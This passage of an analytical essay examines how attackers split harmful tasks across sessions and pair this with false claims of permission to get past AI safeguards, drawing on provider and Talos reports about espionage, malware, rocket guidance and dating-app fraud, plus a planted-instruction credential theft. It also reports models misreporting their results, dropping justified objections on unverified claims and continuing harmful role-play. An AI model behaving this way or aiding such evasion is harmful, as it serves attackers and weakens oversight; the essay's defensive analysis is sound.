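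The formula suggests that a defender has better prospects when a dangerous task needs at least one part that hardly anyone else asks for, because blocking that part would affect few honest people. A monitor needs to block only one part of each task, so D depends on the part that the fewest honest people want. The functions in Sun and colleagues' tests are the opposite case, since ordinary programmers might want any of them.

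Providers can also look for evidence outside the requests. Sun and colleagues list reliable identification, payment, reputation, limits on use, and tighter control over what people can do with the answers. For example, a provider that verifies its customers' identities can link accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Honest users then lose some privacy, and those who can't or won't identify themselves may lose access.

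### Keeping the data

A monitor can compare a request with last week's only if someone has kept those earlier requests, or at least a summary of them. Many companies that buy access to AI models insist on zero data retention, which means the provider stores nothing they send or receive.

Anthropic briefly prioritised monitoring. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026, the company kept all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept data from those plans.

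Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI began testing a system called Private Safety Processing with some customers. The system is meant to find patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning, while maintaining zero data retention for the customer.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement for Fable 5.1 in September, after business customers objected. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes a replacement that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls.

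Both arrangements protect business secrets better than a central store does, but they may make it harder to detect an attack spread over several customers, because comparing customers requires collecting some information about each of them in one place. Time limits on storage have a similar effect. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days, its monitor can't connect a request made in March with one made in May.

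Monitoring also affects people whose data never leaks. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and note that false alarms can send honest conversations to human reviewers. This burden falls more heavily on people who defend computer systems, because they ask many of the same questions as attackers. According to the instructions for Brown and colleagues' monitor, its policy can block legitimate defensive work.

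### Work done elsewhere

Even a provider that logged every request and identified every user would have records only of its own service. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker might use different companies' models for different parts of a task. In the setup Jones and colleagues described in 2024, a weaker model plans the task and combines the results, and it can run on the attacker's own computer, where no provider monitors it.

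Companies could warn one another about suspicious accounts, as banks do about fraud. This would mean sharing information about their customers, some of them innocent, with competitors. They would still miss any part of the work done on a downloaded model.

The pupil who took the strict tutor's explanation of a novel to an unrestricted chatbot would be just as hard to catch. Even if the school kept every word of the pupil's sessions with the tutor and compared them with every other pupil's, it would find only good questions about a novel.

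## What recorded misuse shows

Real attackers split their work too, and companies have caught some of them doing it. AI providers can read what an attacker sent to their models, and security companies sometimes recover the logs that AI tools leave on an attacker's computer. These records show what attackers tried and what they got. But the records don't come from experiments, so it is much harder to tell which of an attacker's methods produced the result.

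### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned the accounts as it found them.

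Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for instance to decide whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it.

The attackers had built a framework that used Claude Code as one component. The framework gave small technical tasks to separate copies of Claude, tracked the attack's progress, and collected results across many sessions. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate "when evaluated in isolation", and the copies doing the tasks did not have the wider context.

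Splitting can't be the whole explanation, however. Anthropic also says the framework used Claude to divide the attack into tasks. If so, at least one copy probably worked from a broader description than the others, and something else must have led that copy to help. Some of the tasks, such as extracting passwords or creating hidden accounts for later use, would also be hard to mistake for ordinary programming. Security testers do these things too, but the tasks are acceptable only if the company has given permission.

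The attackers falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. In the full report, Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic first mentions that the attackers split the work into smaller tasks, and then mentions the false story.

The story held up long enough for the campaign to begin, but the sustained activity eventually exposed it. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first announced thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day. The detection supports the case for monitoring activity over time, though a more patient attacker would have left a less noticeable pattern.

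Claude also made mistakes that could spoil a chain of answers. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results.

Outsiders can verify little of this account. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. It estimated Claude's share of the work from the volume and timing of requests, but a large share of the work may not include the most difficult parts. In critical notes on the report, mbgsec (2025) raised a different concern, that Anthropic could apparently decide to read what its users were doing.

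### What attackers' own logs contain

On 4 August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of logs from attackers' machines. It covers several AI tools from different providers, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

Talos found that safeguards had provided little protection and that attackers rarely needed elaborate methods to get past them. Many claimed to own the systems they were attacking or to have permission to test them. Some wrote the claim into files that the AI tool read in every session, so they didn't have to repeat it. Others split risky work across sessions and files.

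The clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, an attack framework that could run a whole operation without human help. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no evidence that any model had objected. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Oasis Security also analysed the framework.

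Talos calls the splitting Hephaestus's core technique for evading safeguards. But the operators also worded their instructions neutrally, which may have helped just as much. Talos adds that uncensored models running on an attacker's own computer have no safeguards to evade, so a lack of refusals is little evidence of evasion unless we know which model the agents were using.

In other logs, a false claim worked even though the operator had not split up the task. In one, a model described a bulk-mail plan as "phishing-adjacent", partly because the recipients had never signed up for the service. The operator replied that they were former users of the service. The model accepted this without evidence, withdrew its objection, and made up an explanation for details that contradicted the claim. It had already recognised what was wrong with the plan, so the operator had not succeeded by hiding the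 full plan from it.

In another log, someone asked for a tool that floods a network with traffic, supposedly to test defences on their own home network. The model objected more and more strongly as details accumulated that didn't fit this cover story. By then it had supplied the basic tool, and the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

Recorded misuse suggests that splitting a task and deceiving the model can support each other. A false claim makes a suspicious part look acceptable, and spreading the parts over several sessions keeps the model from seeing everything that contradicts the claim.

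Some attackers who met refusals used neither method. One of them switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

### Further cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the case that comes closest to showing what an attacker gains by splitting up a task, an Iranian actor was building malware and fake login pages to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The actor also divided projects into individually harmless web-development requests, and Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the work was spread over later, smaller sessions.

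Here the same actor pursued similar goals through both direct and split requests, and splitting seems to have helped. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so the size of the effect is unknown. The two sets of requests may also have differed in other ways. For example, the actor may have asked directly for the worst things and split up the milder ones, or learned from early refusals how to word later requests.

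In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help find out why. Its members already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, so it is hard to say how much Claude's answers helped them.

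A Russian procurement manager's requests looked far more ordinary. They included price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic describes as "individually mundane". Together they helped the manager seek goods with military uses while hiding who would receive them. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way round European trade controls. A filter would have had a good chance of detecting the scheme from the briefings, though it might have found nothing wrong with the price enquiries alone. Real attackers don't always take as much care to keep every request innocent as researchers do when they design a benchmark.

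Of these cases, a network of dating apps may come closest to a harmful result built from permitted behaviour. A China-based studio had Claude play the people users thought they were meeting. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. The apps turned the conversations into fraud by presenting the characters as real and charging users to continue. In a few exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character.

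The studio used other companies' models to edit pictures and to suggest replies for the real people it mixed in with the invented ones. Each provider's records therefore covered only part of the operation.

### Where the parts came together

In these cases, the attackers or their software combined the answers outside the conversation, or an agent produced the result through its actions in the world. No model reassembled a forbidden request from fragments scattered through one conversation. The attackers also ran the models through accounts they controlled, so they did not need to take over anyone else's agent.

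Another criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report, a Russian speaker, planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over its stored credentials, including keys to several providers' models. The attacker used the stolen keys for further attacks. As in return-to-libc, outside input made a trusted system misuse its own permissions. However, Anthropic doesn't describe a chain of harmless steps, and a filter could forbid the single act of giving credentials to a stranger.

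| Case | What combined the parts | Resemblance to return-to-libc |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | The attackers' framework, acting on victims' networks | Moderate: mostly existing tools in an order the attackers chose, but run from their own accounts |
| Hephaestus | The operators' framework, acting on victims' networks | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Iranian malware | The actor, outside the model | Loose: Claude wrote new code, which the actor assembled elsewhere |
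| Rocket guidance | The group, in its own software and hardware | Loose, for the same reason |
| Procurement | The manager, through dealings with suppliers | Very loose: the parts were documents and information |
| Dating apps | The studio's apps, which presented the characters as real | Loose: the model did permitted work, but the studio controlled it throughout |
| Stolen credentials | The victim's testing system, on the attacker's instructions | Close in who controlled the system, but with no known chain of permitted steps |

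The espionage campaign is in the table largely because of the tools it used. The group wrote little new attack software and relied mostly on freely available security-testing programs. Most of the code it did write connected those programs to Claude, much as a return-to-libc attacker arranges functions that already exist.

### Separating splitting from deception

Suppose a pupil falsely tells an AI tutor that they are a teacher preparing a model answer, then asks for an essay one paragraph at a time, and the tutor supplies every paragraph. The school can't tell from the full conversation whether the tutor would have refused without the lie, or whether the lie alone would have been enough to get the whole essay at once.

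The espionage campaign raises the same problem. Suppose attackers who both lie and split their tasks succeed 60% of the time. Splitting adds very little if lying alone would succeed 55% of the time, but it accounts for most of the success if lying alone would succeed only 5% of the time. A record of attackers who did both would look the same in both cases.

Separating the effects of splitting and of the false claim would require testing the same task whole and split, each with and without the claim. Kothamasu and colleagues made part of this comparison and found that splitting alone removed most of the refusals, so deception isn't always necessary. But real attackers' requests would often look less innocent than the parts in those tests.

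A provider could get closer to an answer by replaying logged requests to the same model in a safe test environment, first with the false claims removed and then with the split parts rejoined. Neither Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign nor Talos' analysis includes such a test.

Attackers may also split work for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The group in Yemen had one copy of Claude write code, another do research and a third review the code, much as a manager would divide work among engineers. Anthropic says the operating model of the 2025 espionage campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that publicly available frameworks now provide much of the same structure. An attacker who uses one may split a task only because the software works that way.

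### Attacks that left no record

Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are not typical misuse, since it chose them for being notable and new. Larger samples are also selective. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts, all of which Anthropic had banned. Talos could study only attackers whose logs had survived on machines where researchers could find them.

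Providers can record only the misuse they detect, so their records probably miss many of the attacks that most resemble the theoretical worry, in which every request is innocent. Suppose 100 attackers split their tasks and also tell suspicious lies, while another 100 split theirs into requests that are all innocent. If a provider catches half of the first group and 2% of the second, its records will contain 50 attackers who lied and two who didn't. Splitting without deception would appear rare even though it was just as common.

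The records can also make splitting look more effective than it is. Someone who splits a task badly, gets a useless result and gives up may never attract an investigation, and a company that does find such a case has little reason to publish it.
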